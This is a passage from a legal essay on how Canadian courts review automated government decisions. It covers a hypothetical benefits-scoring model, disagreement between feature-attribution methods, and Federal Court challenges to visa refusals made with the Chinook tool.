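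The tribunal had also overlooked the Refugee Convention, which generally forbids states to return refugees to places where they face persecution. Nobody had raised the Convention at the tribunal, but the immigration statute required the tribunal to interpret the law in line with Canada's human rights treaties. The Court concluded that only Mason's reading was reasonable and saw no point in sending the case back. It also cancelled the deportation order against Seifeslam Dleiow, the other man in the appeal, because the tribunal in his case had adopted the same interpretation.

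Some lawyers thought the Court had come close to deciding the question for itself. *Reasonableness Prevails, but It's Starting to Look Like Correctness*, a commentary from the law firm Aird & Berlis, advises tribunals to address every relevant argument expressly. The two judges who wrote separately in *Vavilov* had feared something similar. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, they thought the majority gave judges too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. *Mason* supports that worry somewhat, since the Court ended by declaring what the provision meant. But it reached that point by comparing Mason's written arguments with the tribunal's reasons and finding that the tribunal had not answered several of them.

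A person challenging an automated decision can make the same comparison without understanding the model. If she told the agency that its income data were out of date and the refusal letter does not address the point, she has a good argument that the decision is unreasonable, regardless of how the software processed the data. She can make this argument only if she knew enough about the data to complain before the agency decided. If she did not, she may still be able to rely on the Refugee Convention part of *Mason*. Where a statute requires an official to consider something, such as an applicant's health, and neither the official nor the model took it into account, the omission may make the decision unreasonable even though nobody raised it.

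### Decisions without reasons

In *Mason*, the judges had written reasons to examine. When the law does not require reasons, the court uses the whole record to work out why the official made the decision. The majority in *Vavilov* wrote, in a passage quoted by Daly, that the reasoning behind such a decision "will not usually be opaque". A policy or an exchange of letters will often reveal it.

When the record does not show why a decision was made, judges focus on the outcome and ask whether it was reasonable given the law and the facts. The majority insisted that this review is no less robust and merely "takes a different shape". Canada Regulatory Review describes a Manitoba case in which a minister gave no official reasons for a decision. The judge looked at the record, asked whether the province had acted unreasonably, and upheld the decision.

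A missing explanation is more damaging when the law requires reasons. If the reasons do not explain an essential part of the decision, and the judge cannot infer the explanation from the record, the decision will generally fail.

Suppose a licensing officer refuses to renew a taxi driver's licence. The file contains the application, a risk score of 82 and a policy that drivers who score above 80 should be refused, but nothing that explains the score.

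If the driver was entitled to reasons, the result may depend on whether the court treats the score as evidence or as a substitute for the officer's reasoning. An official can rely on a laboratory's blood test without explaining the chemistry, and courts rarely interfere with findings of fact unless the official badly misunderstood or ignored the evidence. If the court treats the score like a blood test, a short letter citing it may be enough.

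But a blood test gives the officer a fact to weigh, whereas a score for "risk to passengers" may answer the very question she must decide under the statute, which is whether this driver is safe to license. If she adds nothing to the score, she has given a conclusion without explaining it, and the refusal should fail. A study showing how often drivers with scores above 80 later harmed someone would help the agency. It could justify using the model, but it would not explain why this driver scored 82 or show whether the officer considered what he told her.

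If the driver had no right to reasons, his position would be much weaker. The court would ask whether the evidence could support a refusal. A spotless driving history might make the refusal look untenable, but with a few old complaints on file, either result might seem reasonable and the refusal would probably stand. The majority was confident in this kind of review because the record usually shows the reasoning, but it usually will not when the reasoning happened inside a predictive model.

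The gap could affect many people, because agencies have a lot to gain from automating minor decisions they make in bulk, and the law is less likely to require reasons for those. Lang (2021), in *Reviewing algorithmic decision making in administrative law*, argues that automation may deprive people even of reasons they are owed, and that it could force lawyers to rethink what justification means. An agency might have a language model write the missing reasons. According to *Vavilov and Generative AI*, such reasons could satisfy *Vavilov* if they were good enough.

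### Expertise and the legislature's choice

How much a court should trust an unexplained score depends partly on why courts defer to decision-makers. In older Canadian cases, including the 1979 strike case, courts deferred partly because of the decision-makers' expertise.

Expertise could also count against an agency. Mondaq's *Edmonton East Capilano Standard of Review Heads South* describes a case in which the Court of Appeal chose the correctness standard because judges knew more than the board about interpreting statutes. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2016 by five votes to four.

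Judges had also long cited the legislature's choice of decision-maker as a reason to defer. *The SCC Vavilov Decision* quotes a 2013 ruling in which the Supreme Court deferred to British Columbia's securities commission because the legislature had put the commission, rather than the courts, in charge of the statute. *The End of Administrative Supremacy* (2024) explains that many supporters of deference wanted courts to respect officials for both their expertise and their "democratic pedigree".

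Since *Vavilov*, courts review an official's decision deferentially solely because the legislature chose her to make it. Her expertise counts only if her reasons demonstrate it. Daly describes this as an exchange in which officials show their expertise and receive deference in return. He also borrows the legal scholar David Dyzenhaus's distinction between "deference as submission", where a judge gives way because of who made the decision, and "deference as respect", where the judge first wants to see good reasons.

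### Whether deference reaches the software

The expertise that courts have respected included knowing how a scheme works and being able to explain a conclusion to an outsider. A labour board, for example, could tell a judge why a ban on replacing strikers would reduce violence. The argument from expertise has some force for software, because a well-tested model may predict more accurately than the officials who use it, but the model's error rate does not explain why it reached a conclusion.

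The legislature's choice is harder to extend to software. When a statute gives a power to a licensing officer, the legislature has not chosen a vendor's model and may never have heard of it. The legislature could expressly authorise automated decisions, and courts would then have to respect that choice. But it would probably have approved automation in general, not the particular model, which the vendor might later change without anyone's approval.

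The government's best reply is that the court would be deferring to the officer or agency the legislature chose, not to software. The officer uses a model as she might use a form, a colleague's memo or a laboratory report. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* distinguishes an algorithm that serves as a decision-maker's tool from one that becomes a new decision-maker. In a visa case quoted by Law360 Canada, the Federal Court held that an officer had made the decision even though software had assembled some of the input, and that the court should review the record and the decision under *Vavilov* as usual.

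This reply is convincing when the officer actually decides. She may read the score, compare it with the rest of the file and explain why she accepts it, and a court should then defer to her reasoning as it would to any other official's. The reply is much less convincing when she approves every recommendation in a few seconds, because she is then not exercising the judgment the legislature chose her to exercise.

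The reply also creates a problem for the government. If the officer is the decision-maker, she must justify the decision, and she cannot answer a serious objection by saying that the model is too complicated to explain. Another ruling reported by Law360 Canada goes further and requires decision-makers to write their own reasons, not leave the task to staff, lawyers or AI.

When software makes the whole decision, a challenger could argue that the person the legislature chose to decide never did. None of the six exceptions in *Mason* clearly covers that argument, so a court would probably ask whether the agency could reasonably read its statute as allowing automation. An agency would find full automation hard to justify under a statute that requires an officer to be personally satisfied of something, and easier under one that provides only that the agency may issue licences.

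## One benefits refusal tested under both standards

In this hypothetical case, a British Columbia statute says that a ministry may pay a monthly allowance to anyone whose need is likely to last at least six months. A woman applies after losing her job. She lives two hours' drive from the nearest benefits office, and she tells the ministry that the only large employer in her district has closed. A predictive model estimates a probability of 0.38 that her need will last six months. The ministry's cut-off is 0.50, so it refuses her, and a tribunal upholds the refusal.

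The model has a defect that nobody in the case knows about. Its designers trained it on past claimants and counted a need as short whenever payments stopped within six months. Many rural claimants had stopped collecting payments because the office was too far away, not because they had found work. The model therefore gives lower scores to people who live far from an office, although distance does not shorten their need.

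The tribunal is imaginary too, because a court reviewing a real claimant's case might not apply patent unreasonableness at all. Under the *Employment and Assistance Act* (BC Laws, 2002), the province's real benefits tribunal decides whether the evidence reasonably supported the ministry's decision, or whether the ministry applied the law reasonably, rather than deciding afresh whether to pay. Osler's *B.C. Court Of Appeal Offers Guidance For Judicial Review Of Administrative Appeals* (2022), a law firm's note, describes a ruling in which five appeal judges refused to "stack" one deferential standard on another. Where an appeal body must itself defer, the court bypasses that body's decision and reviews whether the original decision was reasonable.

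The tribunal in this example decides for itself, has a privative clause and must give written reasons. Section 58 of the *Administrative Tribunals Act* applies, so a court reviews the tribunal's findings and use of discretion for patent unreasonableness. For comparison, suppose another court reviews the same file for reasonableness under *Vavilov*.

### The score alone

Suppose the tribunal writes only that the score is 0.38, the cut-off is 0.50 and the appeal fails.

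Under patent unreasonableness the refusal probably stands, because weak evidence is enough and the score counts as some evidence as long as the file shows what the score estimates. The claimant can argue that the tribunal trusted the score too much. But the trial judge in *Chao* held that a panel does not act in a patently unreasonable way simply by accepting or rejecting a piece of evidence, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia upheld the judge's ruling.

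The court would intervene if the tribunal had misread the score. Arbitration Matters' *Patently unreasonable to prefer one expert over another* reports a tenancy case in which an arbitrator claimed to prefer one expert's report on mould to another's. Neither report supported the arbitrator's conclusion that the mould did not need treatment, and the decision was patently unreasonable. A tribunal would make the same kind of mistake if it took 0.58 for a failing score, but not if it correctly read a number from a badly trained model.

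The thin reasons may not help her either. In *Kovach*, a workers' compensation case that Alexi quotes, the court applied the test to the result and not to the reasoning. In *Sherstobitoff*, a 2019 case that Alexi also quotes, a judge examined both. Osler reports that the five-judge panel in 2022 declined to revise the statutory test in light of *Vavilov*. That makes it harder to argue that *Vavilov*'s requirements for reasons now apply.

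She has a better argument if she leaves the test aside and relies on the tribunal's duty to give reasons. In *Hudson*, a 2009 case that Harper Grey summarises, the real benefits tribunal refused disability status to a woman with epilepsy and a degenerative disc disease. It did not explain what evidence led it to find that her doctor and another assessor had not confirmed a severe impairment. The judge held that failing to give the reasons a statute requires is a jurisdictional error, reviewed that issue for correctness and sent the case to a new panel. The standard for reviewing the adequacy of reasons is not settled, since the judge in *Garbutt*, another benefits case described by Harper Grey, declined to choose one. Even after *Hudson*, the new panel could refuse again, and if it explained its decision properly, a court would review the refusal only for patent unreasonableness.

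On reasonableness review, the claimant should win without this extra step. The Federal Court of Appeal reads *Vavilov* as requiring a reasoned explanation that a court can discern. Here the judge finds only a number and a result, and nothing that connects them to the employer's closure, which was the claimant's main point.

### Template reasons

Now suppose a ministry official sent the claimant a standard letter, and the tribunal adopted its wording. The letter says that the official considered all the information provided, that the claimant's need is unlikely to last six months, and that an assessment tool supports this conclusion.

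The letter adds almost nothing to the score, but it makes the refusal harder to overturn under patent unreasonableness. The tribunal has now made a finding, named the evidence for it and stated that it considered the claimant's submissions. That weakens the argument from *Hudson*, where the tribunal had not disclosed what it relied on. To overturn the refusal, a judge would have to be willing to call the reasons empty, and the claimant cannot prove that nobody read her application.

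A judge reviewing for reasonableness would compare the letter with the claimant's arguments and see that the letter does not mention the employer. The refusal should fail for that reason.

Organisations do produce reasons like these. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed under European Union law after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The paper also tested automated checks on decision records and found that a false record could pass all of them. Similarly, a court can find omissions in a formally complete letter by comparing it with the claimant's arguments, but the comparison cannot show whether the official ever thought about the case.

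### The statutory grounds and the 30% problem

Suppose instead that the ministry gave the tribunal a feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the score. The average applicant scores 0.62, so the claimant is 0.24 below average. Many methods divide that difference among the inputs. If distance from the office has a 30% share, it accounts for 0.072 points of the shortfall, compared with 0.144 points for a 60% share.

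The claimant can now try the Act's four grounds for challenging a discretionary decision. In *Berezoutskaia v. British Columbia (Human Rights Tribunal)*, Justice Smith (2006) held that judges should use these grounds and not the older common law definition of patent unreasonableness.

Arbitrariness is a more promising ground than it sounds because, under Smith, a discretionary decision based on unsupported findings of fact would also be arbitrary. Feeding another person's work history into the model would probably be enough. A decision based on a model that merely performs poorly would be harder to challenge, but if tests showed that the model did no better than chance for rural applicants, she could argue that following it was no more principled than deciding at random.

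Bad faith and improper purpose concern motives, which software doesn't have, so she would need evidence about the people who bought or configured the model. An example would be an email telling the vendor to set the cut-off wherever it would save enough money. Such evidence will be in procurement files rather than her own. *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making* (Szot, 2025) argues that challengers without access to a system's logic carry a burden of proof that is practically impossible to meet.

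A failure to consider what the statute requires is easier to prove, as it is on reasonableness review. The claimant needs only the list of inputs and the tribunal's reasons, and does not have to understand how the model works.

The remaining ground is that the tribunal relied "entirely or predominantly on irrelevant factors". The claimant seems to lose if irrelevant factors account for 30% of the decision and to win if they account for 60%, though this percentage is much less reliable than it looks.

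Some inputs can raise a score while others lower it. Suppose distance lowers her score by 0.18, her work history lowers it by 0.12 and her housing costs raise it by 0.06, for a net fall of 0.24. Distance then accounts for 75% of the net fall, 60% of the total decrease before housing costs offset it, and 50% of all changes in either direction. An expert could defend any of these figures, and the Act does not specify which one counts. The ministry could also have recorded distance as three inputs, such as postcode, travel time and nearest office, each with 20% of the total decrease. Distance would then predominate only if someone added the three together.

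A large share also does not mean that the factor decided the case. If a model simply adds up its inputs, removing a factor's attribution gives the score without that factor. Without distance, the claimant would score 0.524 and pass if its share were 60%, but would score 0.452 and still fail if its share were 30%. Another applicant, who scored 0.46 with distance carrying 30%, would have scored 0.508 without it and received the allowance. A third, who scored 0.20 with distance carrying 60%, would have reached only 0.452 and still been refused. Of these last two applicants, only the one who scored 0.20 has a ground for review under the Act's wording, although distance changed the outcome only for the other.

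Most predictive models do not simply add up the effects of their inputs, so even this subtraction is unreliable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, warn against reading an attribution as the amount by which a prediction would change if the input changed. An expert who wants to know how a shorter distance would have changed the prediction should rerun the model with that distance.

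The ministry might also reply that the tribunal relied on the score, which is relevant, and never considered distance. Courts should reject that reply, because accepting it would let an agency protect any irrelevant factor from review by putting it through a model first.

Under reasonableness review, the claimant must show a sufficiently central flaw, but she need not show that irrelevant factors predominated. A 30% contribution from an input with no apparent connection to her need may be enough if the tribunal did not explain it. The attribution would not supply that explanation, because it shows only that distance lowered the score and gives no reason why a person who lives far from an office should need help for less time.

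### When attribution methods disagree

The claimant's expert might report 60% and the ministry's expert 30%, without either making a mistake. A small calculation shows how.

SHAP, a widely used method, uses a formula from cooperative game theory. It reveals a person's inputs one at a time in every possible order, records how much the prediction changes at each step, and averages the changes. It must fill in values for the inputs it has not yet revealed, and there are different ways to do this.

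Suppose the model uses only distance and, in the ministry's data, everyone who lives far away has a seasonal work history and nobody else does. One version of SHAP fills in hidden inputs with values from other applicants, whether or not the combination is realistic. Revealing the seasonal work history then doesn't change the model's output, so this version attributes the whole 0.24 to distance.

Another version fills in hidden inputs with values that are likely given those already revealed. If it reveals the seasonal work history first, the claimant must live far away, so the prediction falls from 0.62 to 0.38 and revealing the distance adds nothing. If it reveals distance first, the whole fall is attributed to distance. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.12, or 50% of the fall. For the same person and the same model, distance therefore accounts for all of the fall under one version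 and half of it under the other.

Real inputs are seldom perfectly correlated, but Sarpong and Commey note that the inputs to credit scores are often highly correlated, and that the two versions can then give contradictory explanations. They report that experts currently recommend the version that ignores correlations as the default for data in tables. That default would favour this claimant, though a ministry could object that this version runs the model on people who do not exist.

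Disagreement is common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked the inputs identically. Credit scoring is a close cousin of benefits scoring, and three papers from 2026 bear on it or on the general problem:

- *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP with LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around a single case. Across a set of credit-risk data, the methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs but disagreed on the order. The input that LIME ranked first, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP.
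- *XALIGN* (2026) examined German credit data and found broad agreement on some inputs, such as the size and length of the loan. For others, LIME and two forms of SHAP did not always agree even on whether the input helped or hurt the applicant.
- *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept the model fixed but grouped one input, age, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases. Yet in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the setup, the SHAP attribution changed a great deal while the predicted class stayed the same.

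The result about age bands should worry a court that wants to rely on a percentage. A ministry that recorded distance in bands instead of kilometres might refuse almost the same people but give them quite different explanations.

A model's designers can also rig its attributions. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which a model discriminated against real people, but LIME and one form of SHAP produced innocent-looking explanations for its decisions. Both methods test the model on unrealistic, made-up cases, and its designers had trained it not to discriminate in those. If a vendor were found to have done this deliberately, claimants would have the evidence of bad faith that they normally lack.

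Under patent unreasonableness, an honest disagreement between experts helps the ministry. The claimant must prove that distance predominated, and a tribunal that accepts a competent expert's figure of 30% is not being absurd. On reasonableness review, the tribunal would have to explain why it preferred that figure. It could not simply average the two figures to 45%. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* makes a similar point about rankings, that averaging two conflicting ones does not produce a consensus. Sarpong and Commey suggest more useful questions. Did both experts explain the same output, using the same inputs? Did they compare the claimant with the same baseline, and fill in hidden inputs in the same way? How much do their figures vary when they repeat the calculation? If the tribunal asked these questions and explained the answers, a court would have good reason to defer.

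### Errors that no single file shows

An attribution describes the model but cannot show whether the model is right about the world. Someone has to test the model on many cases to find that out.

Suppose caseworkers fully investigate 10,000 files and look for people who qualified but were refused.

| Applicants | Files | Wrongful refusals | Share of files |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Rural | 2,500 | 300 | 12% |
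| Urban | 7,500 | 300 | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |

The error rate is three times as high for rural applicants as for urban ones, but the number of errors is the same in each group, so an ombudsman counting well-founded complaints would see nothing odd. The ministry can also truthfully say that it wrongly refuses only 6% of applicants.

Even 12% is too low an estimate of the risk for a rural applicant who has already been refused. If the ministry refused 1,000 rural applicants and 3,000 urban ones, 30% of the rural refusals were wrong, compared with 10% of the urban ones.

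The claimant can't see any of this in her file, which contains only her own score. A legal clinic could not easily find the pattern either. If it rechecked 50 files from each group, it would expect about six wrongful refusals among the rural files and two among the urban ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 500 files from each group, it would expect 60 and 20, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain, but only the ministry has that many files.

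Suppose the claimant obtains the study and gives it to the tribunal, which still dismisses her appeal. The decision would probably survive review for patent unreasonableness. On these figures 70% of rural refusals were right, so the tribunal could rationally treat hers as more likely right than wrong. The study cannot prove that she is one of the 300. An attribution would strengthen her case, because she could show both that distance lowered her score and that the ministry is more often wrong about people like her. This would still not prove that distance predominated.

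Under reasonableness review, she can use the study to make an argument that the tribunal must answer. If the tribunal ignores it, the court should set the refusal aside. The court should uphold the refusal if the tribunal accepts that the model is less reliable for rural applicants, considers her circumstances itself and explains why she still does not qualify.

She may also want to argue that the disparity is discriminatory, for instance if most people living far from an office belong to one ethnic group. The real benefits tribunal could not decide that, because it has no power under the *Employment and Assistance Act* to apply the Human Rights Code or rule on constitutional questions.

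The likely results are as follows.

| What the court sees | Patent unreasonableness | Reasonableness review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score alone | Refusal probably stands, though the claimant may win separately on the duty to give reasons | Refusal fails because there is no reasoning to follow |
| Score with attributions | Refusal stands at 30%, is open to attack at 60% and probably stands if the experts disagree | Refusal probably fails at 60%, and may fail at 30%, unless the tribunal explains why distance matters |
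| Template reasons | Refusal probably stands | Refusal fails because nobody answered the point about the employer |
| Test data for the whole system | Refusal probably stands | Refusal fails if the tribunal ignored the data, but can stand if it dealt with them |

### The argument from accuracy

The ministry has a serious argument for deference. Suppose that without the model, officials would wrongly refuse 900 of 10,000 applicants (9%), and that the model cuts this to 600. A court that sets aside refusals because nobody can explain the score may lead the ministry to return to a method that wrongly refuses 300 more people. Officials' judgment is opaque too. An official who finds an applicant unconvincing may not know why, and her written reasons may be a rationalisation. Courts have deferred to such judgments for decades. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who criticise unexplainable models, accept that the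 models' efficiency at making predictions can sometimes outweigh the harm of leaving people without reasons.

But if officials err at 9% for both groups, the model helps urban applicants and harms rural ones. Officials would wrongly refuse 225 rural applicants and 675 urban ones, while the model wrongly refuses 300 of each. Its overall accuracy is therefore a weak defence against a rural claimant's challenge.

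The ministry must also have measured accuracy properly. If it tested the model against payment records instead of investigating the files, the test would repeat the mistake in the training data by counting rural people who gave up collecting payments as people who no longer needed them. Many of the 300 rural errors would then count as correct refusals, so a model could pass a careful test of this kind and still give wrong answers to the question in the statute.

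The comparison with human judgment is partly right, since judges cannot see into an official's mind. They instead review the reasons she is willing to sign, which can be checked. If the official writes that the employer is still open, the claimant can produce the closure notice. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that giving reasons also respects people's ability to act for themselves. A claimant who knows why she was refused can correct an error or decide whether to apply again, which she cannot do if she receives only the number 0.38.

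A good model can be useful even without the more deferential test. The tribunal could explain what the score predicts, how often it is wrong for rural applicants and why the employer's closure does not change the result. A court reviewing for reasonableness would then have expertise to defer to, and the ministry could keep using the model, though it would also have to read the claimant's application.

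## Canadian visa refusals processed with software

The Federal Court of Canada has heard a series of challenges to visa decisions that officers made with the help of software. The applicants wanted to study, work or visit someone in Canada. In each case, the officer refused the visa because he or she was not satisfied that the applicant would leave when the permitted stay ended.

The Federal Court reviews these refusals for reasonableness under *Vavilov* and demands little of officers. In *Safarian* (2023), it accepted that officers face a "deluge" of applications and need not write long or detailed reasons. Officers also owe applicants little procedural fairness, because a foreign national has no unqualified right to enter Canada.

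### What Chinook does

Most of the challenges concern a tool called Chinook. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, developed it in 2018 as temporary applications increased. Chinook runs in Excel and displays information from the department's case database, such as age and marital status, in columns. According to the Federal Court in *Mehrara* (2024), officers review the file in one module, where they can also consult the application materials, and decide in another, which offers pre-written reasons for refusal that they can tailor to the applicant.

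Officers can also type working notes, which a user manual compares to post-it notes. The spreadsheet holds these notes and any risk indicators, which warn of patterns the department has noticed in other applications. The department deletes the Chinook material every day, but the case database keeps the officer's final notes and often a line recording that the officer processed the file "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

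In IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, officials say that Chinook is not AI and that the media have wrongly suggested it is. They describe it as a processing aid that presents a client's information in a more convenient format and does not make or recommend decisions. According to Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department also says that Chinook contains no decision-making algorithms.

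This seems right, since a spreadsheet that displays an applicant's age doesn't predict anything. But software can influence a decision without being AI. An officer who reads an application in spreadsheet columns may overlook a document that fits none of them, and a menu of ready-made refusals makes some reasons easier to give than others.

### Predictive triage and risk patterns

The department uses predictive models in other parts of the process. In 2018 it began using them to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 it added a model for all other countries. The models direct files to officers and automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications. Similar tools now handle applications from spouses and from some temporary residents already in Canada. The Ontario Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice*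 reports that the department issues some approvals without an officer opening the file. The government told Parliament that its systems "do not use opaque AI" (openparliament.ca, 2024).

Another system, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, has used machine learning since 2023 to look for risk patterns, starting from past cases in which officers confirmed misuse, such as forged documents. The department uses these patterns to select new applications for checking. IRCC says front-line officers do not see the tool's output directly. According to evidence in *Mehrara*, a separate risk unit decides whether to investigate a file and passes the results to the officer.

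The department says that none of these systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. This restriction appears to be the department's own policy rather than a statutory limit. Section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act permits automated systems to make decisions, so an applicant would struggle to argue that Parliament never contemplated automation.

The policy affects which disputes reach a court. Applicants whom a model approves have nothing to challenge, and the rest go to an officer, who may refuse them and sign the reasons. The department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a sign that they should refuse. Only refusal rates across many files would show whether the training works, and a challenger has only one file. The rulings that follow are therefore about a spreadsheet, although the predictive models raise harder questions.

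### The first objections to Chinook

The issue arose in 2022 in *Ocran*, a challenge to a study permit refusal. The department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets and filed an affidavit to try to settle whether their absence made the record deficient. The court dismissed the case on other grounds and left the question open, according to *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision Making*, a review of the cases by CILA, an association of immigration lawyers.

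Majid Haghshenas, a 33-year-old Iranian, wanted to open a business in British Columbia installing and servicing elevators and escalators. The visa officer doubted his plan, which projected first-year profits of more than $540,000 without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that artificial intelligence had generated the decision through Chinook, and that no decision made with Chinook could be reasonable until the government explained how machine learning had replaced human input.

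In *Haghshenas*, the Federal Court (2023) dismissed the application for judicial review. Justice Brown found that an officer had made the decision, though he accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. He wrote that the court had to assess whether the decision was reasonable by looking at the decision and the record, and that to do otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

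Brown thus took Chinook to be AI, contrary to the government's account, but this did not affect his decision because he held that the use of AI was irrelevant. His approach works if a flaw in the software can be detected from the reasons or the record. If the software leads an officer to miss a document, the process has affected the substance of the decision, and a judge who reads only the officer's conclusions may not notice.

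The same lawyer represented Afzal Raja, who had run a Pakistani restaurant in Iran for 30 years and wanted to open another in Georgina, Ontario. Raja argued that Chinook let officers extract data from many files at once and produce notes in a fraction of the usual time, so nobody had properly assessed his application. In *Raja*, Justice Ahmed of the Federal Court replied that the applicant could have shown how the tool made the process unfair in his own case, but had offered no evidence of a connection. He added that Chinook is not intended to assess evidence or make decisions.

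The officer in *Raja* wrongly wrote that Raja was not a director of his own company, when the company's papers listed him as one. Ahmed considered this a minor error that did not undermine the refusal. An officer could make such a mistake by skimming the document or by relying on an incomplete summary of it, and Raja could not find out which had happened.

### Template sentences in the reasons

Applicants did better when they challenged the reasons given for a refusal. Farshid Safarian, an industrial engineer from Iran, had been admitted to an MBA program. The officer objected that his earlier studies were in another field, that he had held the same job for seven years, and that his employer had promised him a promotion without mentioning a raise.

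Justice Grammond observed that the notes consisted largely of stock phrases that he saw repeatedly and that appeared to come from Chinook. He accepted stock phrases if the court could tell that the officer had thought about the facts. But he found the main reasons "devoid of logic", because people often take an MBA after a first degree in something else, and a promotion is a benefit even if the letter doesn't give a salary. At the hearing, the minister's lawyer suggested a better reason, that Safarian's duties after the promotion seemed identical to his current ones. Grammond refused to consider it because the officer had never mentioned it.

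Five days later, the Federal Court (2023) set aside another of these refusals in *Khosravi*. Kimia Khosravi had left engineering to work as a tour guide and planned to build a resort hotel on family land in northern Iran. She applied for a one-year diploma in hotel and tourism management. The officer replied in three stock sentences that the diploma was at a lower level than her previous degree, seemed redundant and was not worth the cost.

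Grammond, who also heard this case, thought that perhaps one sentence would have been enough to justify calling the course redundant. The officer did not write one, so Grammond concluded that the officer had not considered the facts. It appeared to him from the notes that the officer had picked out a few facts and ticked the matching boxes. He did not know whether Chinook had caused this, but wrote that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

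As in *Mason*, the gap between what the applicant wrote and what the decision-maker answered was enough to make the decision unreasonable. In a later study permit case, the Federal Court cited *Safarian* and found a similar gap. It inferred from the note about Chinook 3+ that the software had generated the stock phrases.

### Mehrara and the missing spreadsheets

Fatemah Mehrara had trained in chemical engineering and run a production business in Iran until the pandemic halted it. A Canadian university accepted her for a master's degree in global management. She wrote in her study plan that she wanted to learn about supply chains, project management and finance so she could run a profitable workshop. She intended to bring her son, while her husband stayed in Iran.

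The officer could not see a "logical progression" in Mehrara's career, wondered why a self-employed person would study at all, and thought that travelling with her son weakened her ties to Iran. Justice Battista found these reasons unreasonable. The officer had not explained why Mehrara would have less incentive to return to Iran when her husband was still there. Justice Battista quoted an earlier ruling that refusing a student because a child is coming too amounts to refusing everyone who brings a family member. The officer had also failed to explain why she preferred her own doubts to the detailed study plan.

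Mehrara could have won on that alone, but she and her son also challenged the software, and they were better prepared than Haghshenas or Raja. They had a 1,105-page affidavit from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who was studying automation in government, and the transcript of the officer's cross-examination. The government asked the court to strike out the affidavit as legal argument. Battista admitted it as background on the technology and as support for the fairness arguments, but gave no weight to the parts that argued law. His ruling should help later challengers, since courts usually admit little evidence from outside the record.

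The applicants first argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, meaning that it had stopped her from deciding for herself. They cited their own estimate of how little time she had spent on the file, her failure to produce the training materials, and the similarity between her affidavit and another officer's. Battista called the argument speculative. The department disputed the estimate, and a government lawyer might have drafted both affidavits.

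They also asked him to drop, whenever an officer uses Chinook, the long-standing presumption that officials have considered all the evidence before them. He refused, because officials would otherwise have to list and analyse every document. He added that the presumption should not be hard to overcome where the evidence is important. A court can see from the reasons whether the officer dealt with that evidence, and the applicant does not need the whole file to show that the officer did not.

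The applicants' last argument was that the record was incomplete without the working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet. The usual remedy is a motion asking the court to order production of relevant documents, but the applicants had not brought one because the department had deleted the material. Battista decided the question as if they had, and held that relevance depends on what the application for review is essentially about. This one was about a mismatch between Mehrara's evidence and the officer's reasons, so Battista needed only the evidence and the reasons to decide it.

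He then went through the items:

- Working notes record passing thoughts, which the final reasons replace. He thought them marginally relevant at most, and thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read them.
- Risk indicators could matter in another case, because a badly constructed pattern might introduce bias. But the database showed "N/A" for this file, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were.
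- The spreadsheet only arranged information that was already in the database, apart from the working notes. Tao himself did not know whether it still showed officers historical trends.

Battista closed by warning that the record might not be complete in other cases, particularly where risk indicators were present, and that the department's daily deletion "may not reflect best practice". He thought the requirement in *Vavilov* that officials justify their use of power would be "hollow" without a basic understanding of how they exercise it.

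Under the ruling, a challenger has to make the tool relevant in her application before a court will order production, but she would need the material to know what to allege. By then the department has deleted it. Battista wrote that if a production order turns up nothing, the court should take that into account when it decides whether the decision was justified. He quoted Stratas, the appeal judge, who had warned that officials could immunise their decisions from review by improperly withholding what they relied on. An applicant whose file carries a risk indicator should therefore complain about it from the outset and seek production even if she expects to receive nothing.

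### The demand for "clear evidence"

In *Espinosa Cotacachi*, decided later in 2024, a woman argued that officers must have relied on software because they refused her whole family in similar terms. The judge answered that the relatives had filed the same documents and that different reasons would have been more troubling. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* suggests that this ruling and the next one may be creating a new standard of proof that requires "clear evidence" from an applicant before the use of Chinook calls a decision into question.

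The next case was *Pjetracaj*. Pal Pjetracaj, an Albanian, wanted to spend two or three weeks with his son and first grandchild. The officer noticed a deposit of US$10,000 made the day before the date of his bank statement, and refused him because he had not shown where his money came from. Pjetracaj argued that the officer had handed the decision to Chinook. He supported this with a few pages of a paper written for a 2019 lawyers' conference.

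Justice Go excluded the paper, which was about the triage pilot for China and India, not Chinook, and stated that there were no automatic refusals. The Federal Court (2025) dismissed the application, holding that there was no evidence that Chinook had made the decision and that its use alone does not cast doubt on a refusal. Mondaq reports that there was no evidence the officer had used Chinook, but the file notes recorded its use. Pjetracaj lacked evidence of what difference Chinook made.

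Go treated the phrase "clear evidence" as a summary of earlier rulings, in which applicants had offered almost no evidence, so it is probably not a new standard of proof. But a lower court or a government lawyer could easily quote it as one. Applicants would then find it hard to meet, because the government deletes the evidence they need every evening.

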